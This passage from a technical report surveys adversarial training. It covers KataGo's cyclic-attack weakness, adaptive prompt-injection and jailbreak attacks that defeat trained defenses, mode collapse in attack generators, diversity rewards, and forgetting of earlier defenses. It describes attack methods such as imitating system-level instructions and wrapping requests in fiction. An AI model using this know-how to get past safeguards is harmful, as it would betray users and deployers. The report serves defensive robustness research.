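KataGo is a strong open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search looks ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much the program searches before each move. In 2023 researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a KataGo network searching 4,096 visits per move. The adversary otherwise plays poorly, and human amateurs beat it. Its *cyclic attack* lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until too late, whereas a human can easily escape by capturing the small group first.

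In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness. In this report's terms, KataGo is the policy and the adversary is the generator. They chose Go because it should be an easy case, since the program is far better than any human, an attacker can only place stones on legal points, and the game is zero-sum. Their adversaries trained against frozen copies of KataGo and could query them on any position, but had no access to the weights.

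KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun one defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. This worked well against the original adversary. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

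The pattern repeated on later networks. Tseng and colleagues trained a cyclic adversary against a network from December 2023, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

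### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have collected, so Tseng and colleagues also built a full loop that alternated between training the policy and training the adversary. It began with the original adversary and a 2022 KataGo network that had no training against cyclic attacks. In each round the policy trained first, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Once its win rate leveled off, the adversary trained against a frozen copy of the new policy, starting from the adversary's previous version. The policy searched very little at first and more as the adversary improved. This phase ended when the adversary was winning most games against the policy at a high enough number of search visits, or when it had used up its share of computing power.

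At 256 visits, the policy soon learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. After nine rounds it also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably partly because its training data still included games from every earlier round. A developer who looked only at these results would have thought the loop had worked.

The results were different against three attackers that the policy had not trained against. The ninth-round adversary continued training from the eighth-round one. The other two trained directly against the finished policy, skipping the loop's intermediate policies. The "atari" adversary, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, started from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The "stall" adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and learned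 to pass on its first few moves.

| Attacker | Policy's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 visits | 59% |
| Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Atari adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| Atari adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Stall adversary | 512 visits | 91% |
| Stall adversary | 4,096 visits | 5% |

Training the atari adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the policy. Its slightly larger search, 600 visits per move against the policy's 512, doesn't explain its success. It still won 13% of games with no search, and the stall adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

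More search clearly helped against the two new attackers, but not enough against the ninth-round adversary. The 4% and 5% results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because the original adversary made little progress for several hundred days of GPU time before suddenly finding a strategy that worked at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the atari adversary had reached its limit or needed more training.

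Nine rounds is also a short run. In some of the later rounds the adversary made slow progress and never trained against a policy that searched with more than 64 visits, so the next policy had a weak opponent to learn from. The experiment shows that this loop, with this attack method and budget, left the policy exploitable. A loop with a faster attacker might do better.

### Many shapes of one weakness

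Nearly all the reliable attacks were cyclic. The adversaries differed in where they built the ring, how large it was, and what they put inside it. The second-round adversary placed a very large group in the middle, while the ninth tended to use a small diamond. The atari adversary's attack was also cyclic, but its ring was elaborate and left many of its own stones open to capture. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the policy seems to have learned a separate defense for each shape.

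One reason may be that rings rarely occur in ordinary self-play. They also vary in size, in the condition of the group inside, and in how many moves each side needs to make a capture, which allows a huge number of combinations. Each adversary settles on one combination that works, and training doesn't reward it for finding others, so the policy trains against a narrow range of rings. Eighteen percent of the games can then involve rings, with nearly all of those rings being of the same kind.

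Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they built up information about the board from small neighboring regions, which could make a long ring hard to recognize. They trained a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly, until it played at about the level of top professionals. A cyclic adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

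That makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way gives a network little incentive to explore unusual positions. They did not test this by training a comparable program without self-play.

Later work hasn't overturned the result. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Go network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on human games. The network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. That is a large improvement, but the adversary had not trained against either network. KataGo's first official release with transformer models came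 in July 2026, and the project planned to use them in its main training run. The announcement describes them as stronger and more efficient but doesn't mention cyclic attacks. Someone would need to train new adversaries against these networks to find out whether the weakness is gone.

### Four tests of robustness

The Go results look good or bad depending on where the test attacks come from. Developers use four kinds of test, which are easy to confuse because each produces an attack success rate.

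| Test | Source of the attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training adversary | The generator that the policy just trained against | The ninth-round Go policy won about 97% of games against the eighth adversary |
| Replayed attacks | Older generators or public collections, unchanged | The May 2023 KataGo network won 94% of games against the original adversary |
| Held-out attacks | Attacks kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks on each held-out test |
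| New adversary | A generator optimized against the finished policy | The atari adversary won 81% of games against the ninth-round policy |

A good score against the training adversary shows that the policy learned. Replayed attacks show whether old fixes still work. Held-out attacks show whether the policy generalizes beyond the examples it saw, but they aren't tailored to its remaining weaknesses. Only a new adversary searches for the worst case, which is the first term in the gap above, and its success rate is only a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

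*ToolHazard* (2026) includes a clean held-out test. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three prompt injection strategies and another copy on six, and tested both on the three strategies that the first copy had not been trained on. The first copy came within 1.5 percentage points of the second on both reported measures, which is good evidence that the training carried over from one style of injection to another. But people had written all six strategies in advance, and the researchers left the automatic discovery of new ones to future work, so the experiment can't show how well the model would resist an attacker who invents a new strategy.

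*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains a model on six families of fixed attacks, then tests it on five other families and on six attack methods that adapt to the model. The fixed tests cover 420 cases, but the adaptive ones cover only 40 because they take far more resources to run. Even if no attack succeeded in those 40 cases, the true attack success rate could still be about 7%.

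*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) gives a design for the fourth test. The researchers use GRPO to train a separate attacker against each model, including the undefended original and two defended versions. Each attacker then writes eight injections for each of 108 tasks it did not train on, 864 in total. Separate training matters because an attacker tuned to the undefended model might miss a weakness that the defense introduced. The researchers also run the attackers on their 100 training tasks, which helps show whether an attacker found a general weakness or memorized those tasks.

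### Adaptive attacks on language-model defenses

Researchers often skip the fourth test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them originally published with attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack suited to each defense and gave it plenty of computing power. The automated attacks all repeatedly propose candidates, score them, and use the promising ones to produce the next batch. One version updates an attacking model by reinforcement learning, another has a language model mutate the best attacks so far, and a third follows gradients. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked every successful attack by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the grader.

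Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Three of them had trained the model on attacks, which makes them the closest to the loops described here:

| Trained defense | Target of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Harmful chat answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Forcing a chosen phrase into the answer | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Hijacking a tool-using agent | 96%, compared with 2% under fixed attacks |

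In most attempts, the reinforcement learning attacker got past these defenses by imitating system-level instructions. This is consistent with overfitting, where the models learned to resist the injections they were trained on without learning that text in the data they process doesn't have the system's authority, however official it looks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude from work on image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, and that only attacks optimized inside the training loop have produced meaningful robustness, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. The Go loop also optimized its attacks during training, but its policy still lost to new attacks of a familiar class. Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defenses, is a detector trained with a min-max objective, and the reinforcement learning attacker still bypassed it in every case.

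Automated attacks may also miss many vulnerabilities. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time. The comparison favors the humans because it pools all the contestants, but it still shows that surviving one automated attacker is weak evidence of safety.

Results for trained defenses have since improved. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model on attacks strengthened by an automated search, which kept the best of 240 attempts, and then tested it against adaptive attacks it had not seen in training. The strongest of these, with a budget of 800 attempts, succeeded 8.8% of the time on AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. Across three leading adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against the new model and 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. The model also resisted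 adaptive injections hidden in images, which its training had not covered.

This is the best evidence here that a policy can generalize beyond the attacker it trained against. It suggests that the strength of the training attacks matters a great deal, but the size of the effect is unclear. The new model also used a different loss function, and the comparison with Meta SecAlign doesn't separate the two changes.

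Adaptive testing also changes the results for leading commercial models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which one language model attacks another across 21 scenarios, reading each response and changing its approach. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeed 0% to 1% of the time when only the first attempt counts, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

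Some of that increase may come from more attempts rather than better ones. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time. A fairer baseline would give a non-adaptive attacker the same 15 attempts. Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that revising attacks still helped.

The choice of attacker also changes the result. Jain and colleagues used three leading models as attackers, and together these found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, had similar average attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. A developer who tests with one attacker on a few scenarios could easily miss a model's worst weakness.

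### How much partial robustness costs an attacker

A defense that can be broken may still be worth having if breaking it takes a lot of computing power. Tseng and colleagues measure this as the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only put an upper limit on that amount, because an attack that needs less may exist. The researchers measured computing power in GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on a V100, an older Nvidia chip.

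Some of the Go figures support the case for partial robustness. Across nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 spent training the policy, so fixing a known attack took far less compute than finding it. High-search play also became harder to exploit. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary took 7,337 GPU-days, including the training of all its predecessors, and won 59% against the hardened network.

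At low search, however, the nine rounds gave almost no protection. The atari adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. A defender can respond by searching more, but going from 512 visits to 4,096 requires eight times as much search on every move, while the attacker has to train only once.

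The atari adversary used 1,401 GPU-days of compute, about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 used to harden the policy, which includes every adversary trained for the hardening. The adversary's share is under 5% only when compared with the policy's total of 28,296 GPU-days, and about 21,700 of those went into KataGo's ordinary training before the loop began. Even the one-fifth ratio favors the attacker.

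Attackers can also build on one another's work. The adversary with the large ring needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training to beat KataGo's May 2024 network, because it started from an existing cyclic adversary. A human expert then reproduced several of the attacks by hand. Once someone has published a working attack, others can exploit the same weakness with very little effort until the developer fixes it.

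For language-model agents, the value of partial robustness depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and whether one success can be reused. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a GPU cluster can break it in a day, though they accept that imperfect filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The 8.8% success rate in *SecPO* came after as many as 800 attempts, so an attacker who can send only a few emails to a monitored agent would probably do worse. But an attacker with a private copy of the same model can make those attempts unnoticed and send only the one that works.

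## Generators that narrow to a few kinds of attack

Each Go adversary settled on one kind of ring, and text generators narrow in much the same way. If wrapping a request in a story gets it past the policy, the generator may soon wrap almost every request in a story. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrowing *mode collapse*. The policy then trains on thousands of versions of one trick and may overfit to it.

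### Why rewarding success leads to repetition

Repeating one attack is optimal for a generator facing a frozen policy. In the small game of email and web attacks, the best response to a policy that guards only email is to send only web attacks. Variety helps the generator only once the policy has adapted enough that the repeated attack works less well than the alternatives.

GRPO strengthens the favorite a little with each update. Suppose attacks of kind $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of the generator's output and succeed with probability $s_k$. The average success rate is $\bar s = \sum_j p_j s_j$, and the average advantage of kind $k$ is roughly

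$$\bar A_k = \frac{s_k - \bar s}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, as before. Any kind of attack that succeeds less often than average becomes rarer, even if it works often. As the favorite takes over, the average climbs toward the favorite's own success rate, which puts the alternatives further below it. An attack that the generator no longer tries earns no reward at all, so the process is hard to reverse.

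*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) records this process in a generator trained to write jailbreaks. Late in one co-trained run, about 85% of the attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. With those rates, the formula gives an average advantage of about +0.03 for the common opening and −0.17 for the rest. The measured advantages were similar, near zero for the common opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the rest over several updates. Training was therefore suppressing attacks that still beat the policy about half the time, which a developer wants the generator to keep finding.

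The narrowing starts early. Tava also examined 72 generator updates from three previous runs, and in every one the successful attacks resembled one another more than the full set of valid attacks did. In the first half of training, new attacks that resembled a success from the previous round did better than other new attacks by 13 to 14 percentage points. A generator that learns from its successes therefore has a narrower set of attacks to move toward from the first update. These findings are correlations, and showing that the reward causes the narrowing would require changing only the reward.

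### How much diversity disappears

The three previous runs come from *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, which measures the loss of diversity. Each run updated a 14-billion-parameter generator 24 times and a smaller chat model 12 times. After each of its own updates, the generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. An *embedding model* then converted each attack into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. The *cosine distance* between two lists, treated as vectors, is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

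Write $d_b(u)$ for the average distance between the attacks written for request $b$ after $u$ updates. *Attack diversity retention* compares this spread with that of the untrained generator:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread.

At the final check, diversity retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while success had kept rising. The untrained generator's first attempt got past the original chat model on at most 4% of the requests, compared with 85%, 58% and 77% for the trained generators' first attempts. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, then fell. No run dropped below 0.75 before its tenth update, so a shorter experiment could have missed the decline.

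Part of the decline is due to attacks getting longer. In two runs they roughly doubled in length, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. Comparing only attacks of similar length gives 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is a smaller but still clear decline.

Retention is also a poor measure of which strategies survive. The first and third runs both finished with a retention of 0.63, so a developer who tracked only that number would not know that the first generator had come close to using a single strategy. By the end of that run, 79% of the successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, compared with 32% in the third run, where three other strategies were still in regular use.

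The design also lacks a comparison reward, since all three runs used the same success-only reward. The runs were measured on the same 26 requests, so their close agreement may not extend to other requests. The decision to stop came after retention had fallen below 0.75 in every run, so the final confidence intervals are somewhat optimistic.

### Varied wording around one idea

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing in AdvGRPO, their system for training generators and policies with GRPO. Their generator came to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. To restore variety, they tried two remedies based on *token entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text. One gives the generator a bonus when its entropy falls too low. The other rescales each update to keep entropy roughly constant. They trained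 three generators, which differed only in the remedy, against GPT-4.1.

| Measure after 200 steps | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Balanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The balanced updates changed almost nothing. The bonus lowered attack success by ten points and added some new settings, such as documentaries, screenplays and training courses. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that they still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Increasing the bonus by half made the generator's text incoherent.

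Both remedies fail for the same reason. A single idea can be worded in many ways, so a generator can have high token entropy while using only one strategy. Rewards based on the whole text have a similar weakness. RL-Hammer, a method for training prompt injection generators, can reward attacks for using different words or having distant embeddings. According to He and colleagues, its generator earned these rewards by changing letter case, rephrasing, or adding irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

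### What narrow attacks do to the policy

The AdvGRPO policy that Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained did well on some tests and poorly on less familiar ones. They compared it with the policy from AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' system. Both policies started from the same 7-billion-parameter chat model. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against each policy. On DAN, a collection of prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona with no rules, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against AdvGRPO's policy and 10.3% against AdvGame's. On WildJailbreak, another jailbreak set, the rates were 21.2% and 8.5%.

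Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow training attacks may explain the gap. That is plausible, but the two systems also use different rewards and training algorithms. In a test of over-refusal, AdvGame's policy answered 81.2% of the harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the AdvGRPO policy, so some of AdvGame's advantage on jailbreaks could come from a general tendency to refuse.

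He and colleagues ran a more direct test on agents under prompt injection. They trained two generators against a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, one with RL-Hammer and the other with a method called PISmith. PISmith's generator broke 69% of the training tasks at least once, and RL-Hammer's broke 33%. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each generator's successful attacks, and tested both copies against three attack methods that neither had seen. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was the weaker one. The most effective of the three methods succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

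With only 40 test tasks, those rates amount to 19 and 11 successful attacks. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and with supervised training. In those three settings, the collections differed by only one or two tasks, and one of the differences favored PISmith. So a generator's success rate is a poor guide to how useful its attacks will be for training. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a lack of variety was the reason.

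### Studies that found more diversity

Two of the co-training systems already described seem to show the opposite. Liu and colleagues report that self-play, in which one network both attacks and defends, produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those from a generator trained against a fixed policy. Wang and colleagues report that the diversity of ARLAS's prompt injections kept rising during training. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons.

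| Study | Compared with | Attacks included | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* | Untrained generator | Latest generator only | 37% to 39% lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Generator trained against a fixed policy | Latest generator only | 17.8% higher |
| Liu and colleagues | Untrained generator | Latest generator only | About 4% higher |
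| Wang and colleagues | Earlier stages of the same run | All generators so far | Rising |

Most of the 17.8% comes from the choice of baseline, because the generator trained against a fixed policy had collapsed and was easy to beat. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each generator into 35 known tactics. One tactic, embedding the request in a detailed narrative, made up 86.3% of the attacks from the fixed-opponent generator, while the most common tactic under self-play made up 29.8%. They also computed an effective number of strategies, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the tactic shares in bits, so five tactics used equally often would score 5. Self-play scored 4.6 and the fixed-opponent generator 1.9. This large difference is in strategies rather than wording, but it mainly shows that self-play avoided a collapse, because its attacks were only about 4% more diverse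 than the untrained model's.

ARLAS's rising figure comes from pooling the attacks written by every checkpoint so far and averaging the distance between them. This average can rise even when each new generator writes less varied attacks. Suppose the first checkpoint's attacks are 0.20 apart on average and the second's only 0.10, but attacks from different checkpoints are 0.30 apart. If both wrote the same large number of attacks, about a quarter of the pairs in the pool come from the first checkpoint, a quarter from the second, and half from one of each. The pooled average is then about 0.225, higher than the first checkpoint's 0.20, although the second generator is half as diverse.

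The formula also includes each attack's distance to itself, which is always zero. With ten attacks per checkpoint, these zeros are 10% of the comparisons for one checkpoint but only 2% when five checkpoints are pooled, so the average distance would rise as checkpoints are added even if the generator never changed.

Pooling is still a sensible choice for ARLAS, because its policy trains against all the saved generators. In a loop that keeps only the latest generator, the policy trains only on the attacks that generator currently writes. A developer should choose between the two measures based on which attacks the policy will train on.

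It remains unclear why attack diversity rose by 4% in one co-trained system and fell by more than a third in another. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues compare attacks across many requests, where differences in topic could hide repetition. But Tava also measured distances between attacks on different requests, and these fell by 41% in the co-trained run.

Timing explains more, because a learning policy delayed the narrowing in Tava's experiment but did not prevent it. Tava trained one generator against a learning policy and another against a frozen one, with the same random seed. After 12 updates, retention was 0.89 with the learning policy and 0.50 with the frozen one. If the experiment had ended there, it would have supported Liu and colleagues' conclusion that co-training protects diversity. After 24 updates, retention was 0.55 with the learning policy and 0.52 with the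 frozen one.

Each condition was run only once, and luck may have contributed to the early gap, because the two runs had already diverged before the learning policy's first update, when their settings were still identical. The policy also learned slowly, with only about a dozen optimization steps per update. A policy that learned faster, as in self-play, might delay the narrowing for longer.

Training against an opponent that also learns isn't enough to keep attacks diverse. Liu and colleagues normally let the model reason privately before it writes an attack. When they removed this step, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all the methods they compared, including training against a fixed policy. Their reward may also help keep attacks diverse, because it gives the generator two different ways to win. The generator has to preserve the meaning of each request it rewrites, and half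 of those requests are harmless ones where it wins by provoking a needless refusal.

### Paying for new strategies

If the problem lies in the choice of strategy, the reward has to measure strategies. PIPETTE (He et al.) takes this approach. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task. Sparse dictionary learning, a statistical method, then compresses these descriptions into a smaller set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. One such strategy might cover attacks that pretend the user's task is already finished, regardless of the task or wording.

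Another language model then judges how completely the existing entries explain each new attack $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this score $E(x)$. The generator's bonus is

$$r_{\text{cov}}(x) = \text{success}(x)\,\bigl(1 - E(x)\bigr)$$

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack that merely rewords a known strategy might have $E = 0.9$ and earn a bonus of 0.1, and one built on an unfamiliar strategy might have $E = 0.2$ and earn 0.8. A failed attack earns no bonus, so the generator can't profit from strange text that does nothing. He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary at regular intervals and keep the old entries. If they kept only recent ones, the generator could return to a forgotten strategy and collect the bonus again.

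The coverage test measured how well each generator's discoveries explained a separate family of attacks that imitate chat formatting. With the 4-billion-parameter model as the target, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were about 0.35 and 0.77. Policies trained with the full PIPETTE method also held the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to between 0% and 10%. That result combines the new generator with a new way of training the policy, so it can't be attributed to the bonus alone. The coverage scores are better evidence that the bonus works, although they depend on one family of attacks and a language model's judgment.

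*CoFiBreak* (2026) applies a related idea to jailbreaks spread over several messages. It argues that embedding distance confuses the attacker's method with the attacker's goal, since two attacks that use the same trick for different goals look far apart. Its reward therefore combines coverage of a list of strategies with a measure of variety that ignores the goal. The generator found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the best competing method, and the model that judges the attacks cost about $24 per training run. However, the list is fixed before training, so the reward can't credit an unlisted strategy as new.

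Cruder diversity terms can also help, but they carry some risk. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a loss that penalized similar attacks raised success on unfamiliar kinds of goals and slightly lowered it on familiar ones. But when the researchers added the same loss to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed for reasons they could not explain, and the generator rarely succeeded.

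Slowing the generator down did not make it more diverse at a similar success rate. Tava halved the learning rate in a third run, and retention after 24 updates was 0.71, compared with 0.55 at the normal rate. But the slower generator had also learned less, succeeding in 53% of its attempts instead of 84%. When both generators were succeeding 40% to 50% of the time, the slower one was less diverse, at 0.75 compared with 0.93.

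Developers could also give the generator a different strategy to try in each batch. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose this but have not tested it, and they also suggest training against a varied pool of policies. Varying only the subject of the attacks is unlikely to be enough. Liu and colleagues' fixed-opponent generator received a wide range of requests but turned many of them into the same few kinds of scenario, such as disinformation campaigns.

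A *quality-diversity archive* builds variety into the search. The developer divides possible attacks into cells, for instance by strategy and by target, and the search keeps the best attack found so far in each cell. New candidates are mutations of stored attacks, and each competes only with the attack stored in its own cell. A very effective story attack therefore can't displace a mediocre translation attack, whereas under GRPO it would. The weakness is that people usually choose the cells, and Wang and colleagues object that such searches also depend on hand-designed mutations and starting attacks, which limits what they can discover. The searches are also slow, and He and colleagues consider them impractical for producing the thousands of attacks that training requires, though they use one to test their finished policies, with 248 attempts per task.

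## Forgetting earlier fixes

When a generator switches to a new kind of attack, the old kind drops out of the policy's training data. The policy can then lose a defense that worked a few rounds earlier, which *DACE* calls defense adversarial forgetting. This is a form of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses an old ability while learning a new one.

### How a defense disappears

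Let $p_k$ be the share of attacks of kind $k$ in the current training data, and $L_k(\theta)$ the success rate of that kind against a policy with weights $\theta$. Training tries to lower

$$\sum_k p_k\, L_k(\theta)$$

Once the generator stops producing kind $k$, $p_k$ is zero and $L_k$ drops out of the sum. But $L_k$ still depends on the weights, and the weights keep moving. A small training step of size $\eta$ against another kind $j$ changes it by about

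$$\Delta L_k \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_k \cdot \nabla L_j$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises $L$ fastest. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, the new lesson also weakens the old attack. If they point in opposing directions, each step against the new attack makes the old one stronger, and nothing in the data pushes back. Training on harmless requests that a generator has made to look forbidden could have this effect, since it teaches the policy to be less suspicious.

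*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that forgetting can be complete in a toy model that mixes an old behavior with a new one. If supervised training uses only new data, the best fit gives the old behavior zero weight, even though the model could represent both perfectly. Forgetting can also happen without shared weights. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) improve a guardrail by revising its written rules, and they keep every past attacker because a rule change aimed at the newest one can reopen an older gap.

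A policy can also get worse at ordinary tasks, such as finding the cheapest flight when nobody has tampered with the page. This needs a separate test, because ordinary skill and resistance to old attacks can decline independently.

### Finding lost defenses in a cross-play matrix

A *cross-play matrix* records how well every generator checkpoint performs against every policy checkpoint. In this invented example, each policy was trained against the generator with the same number. The middle columns show attack success rates.

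| Policy | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10% | 70% | 75% | 81% |
| Policy 2 | 15% | 10% | 65% | 80% |
| Policy 3 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 81% |

Each policy holds its own generator to a 10% success rate, so a developer who looked only at those results would think each round of training had worked. The high rates in the upper right are expected, because new generators should beat old policies. The problem is in the bottom row, where generator 1 again succeeds 60% of the time. The last column shows that the policy has kept its ordinary skill.

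A simple forgetting score compares the newest policy with the best earlier one. Let $m_{ij}$ be the robustness of policy $i$ against generator $j$, meaning 1 minus the attack success rate. After $T$ rounds,

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left[\max_{i<T} m_{ij} - m_{Tj}\right]$$

Against generator 1, robustness has fallen 50 points, from a past best of 90% to 40%. Against generator 2 it has fallen 10 points, so the score, which is the average loss, is 30. With few test attacks, the score will be somewhat too high, because taking the best past result tends to select lucky ones. A score near zero can mean that the policy forgot little or that it never learned a defense.

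*DACE* instead defines forgetting as how much the success rate of attacks that succeeded against an earlier policy has risen since then. This definition can miss lost robustness. Suppose an attack worked 80% of the time when the generator found it, training cut that to 5%, and the rate later climbed back to 70%. By *DACE*'s measure, forgetting is −10 points, because the attack is still weaker than when it was found. The score above counts the 65-point rise from 5% to 70%.

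### Forgetting in a wind farm controller

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, observed forgetting in a simulation of two wind turbines, one downwind of the other. The front turbine slows the air behind it, so a controller can sometimes raise total output by turning the front turbine slightly off the wind to steer its wake past the rear one. The policy is the controller, which receives only sensor readings. The generator is an adversary that receives the true conditions and adds errors to the readings, such as up to 10 degrees in wind direction. The controller's reward is the farm's power relative to a baseline with no wake steering, and the adversary's reward is the negative of that.

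Quick and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the "arms race", each controller trains only against the latest adversary. In "synthetic self-play", each controller trains against opponents drawn with equal probability from all earlier adversaries and ordinary random noise. In "self-play", controller and adversary learn at the same time.

During the arms race, some controllers lost the ability to handle ordinary conditions with no adversary. The controller from iteration 6 could no longer cope with random noise, and the one from iteration 9 could no longer cope with accurate sensors. The study also reports that performance with accurate sensors was lowest at iteration 4 and recovered after iteration 6, which conflicts with the failure at iteration 9. The controllers' defenses were also patchy, since few of them beat the baseline against a broad range of adversaries.

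Quick and colleagues also tested the adversaries against a fixed expert controller that plans with its own wind simulation. In both the arms race and synthetic self-play, later adversaries disturbed this expert less than the first ones had, probably because the later rounds didn't reward them for disturbing it. Wallace and colleagues found no such decline in OpenAI's generator, whose later checkpoints were better at breaking almost every policy checkpoint, old or new. When they trained only the generator, it did well mainly against the policy it had trained on.

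Keeping the old adversaries helped the wind controllers, but not indefinitely. Synthetic self-play gave the best results in nearly every iteration, both with accurate sensors and with random noise, but its controllers lost their skill with accurate sensors after iteration 8. One possible reason is that the training mix had become diluted, since random noise by then made up only about one episode in nine and accurate sensors were not included as a separate condition.

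Finally, Quick and colleagues compared the best controller from each scheme, along with one trained only on random noise. The arms race's seventh controller performed clearly best, producing 7.9% more power than the baseline even in its worst case, while the noise-trained controller lost 39%. In one attack on the noise-trained controller, the adversary set the rear turbine's power reading to zero, and the controller commanded angles so extreme that they would probably break a real turbine.

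This is weak evidence that discarding old opponents works better. Each result averages only five wind conditions, and Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. The choice of checkpoint also mattered a great deal. The winning controller came from iteration 7, but the one from iteration 9 failed with accurate sensors.

### Why the Go policies remembered

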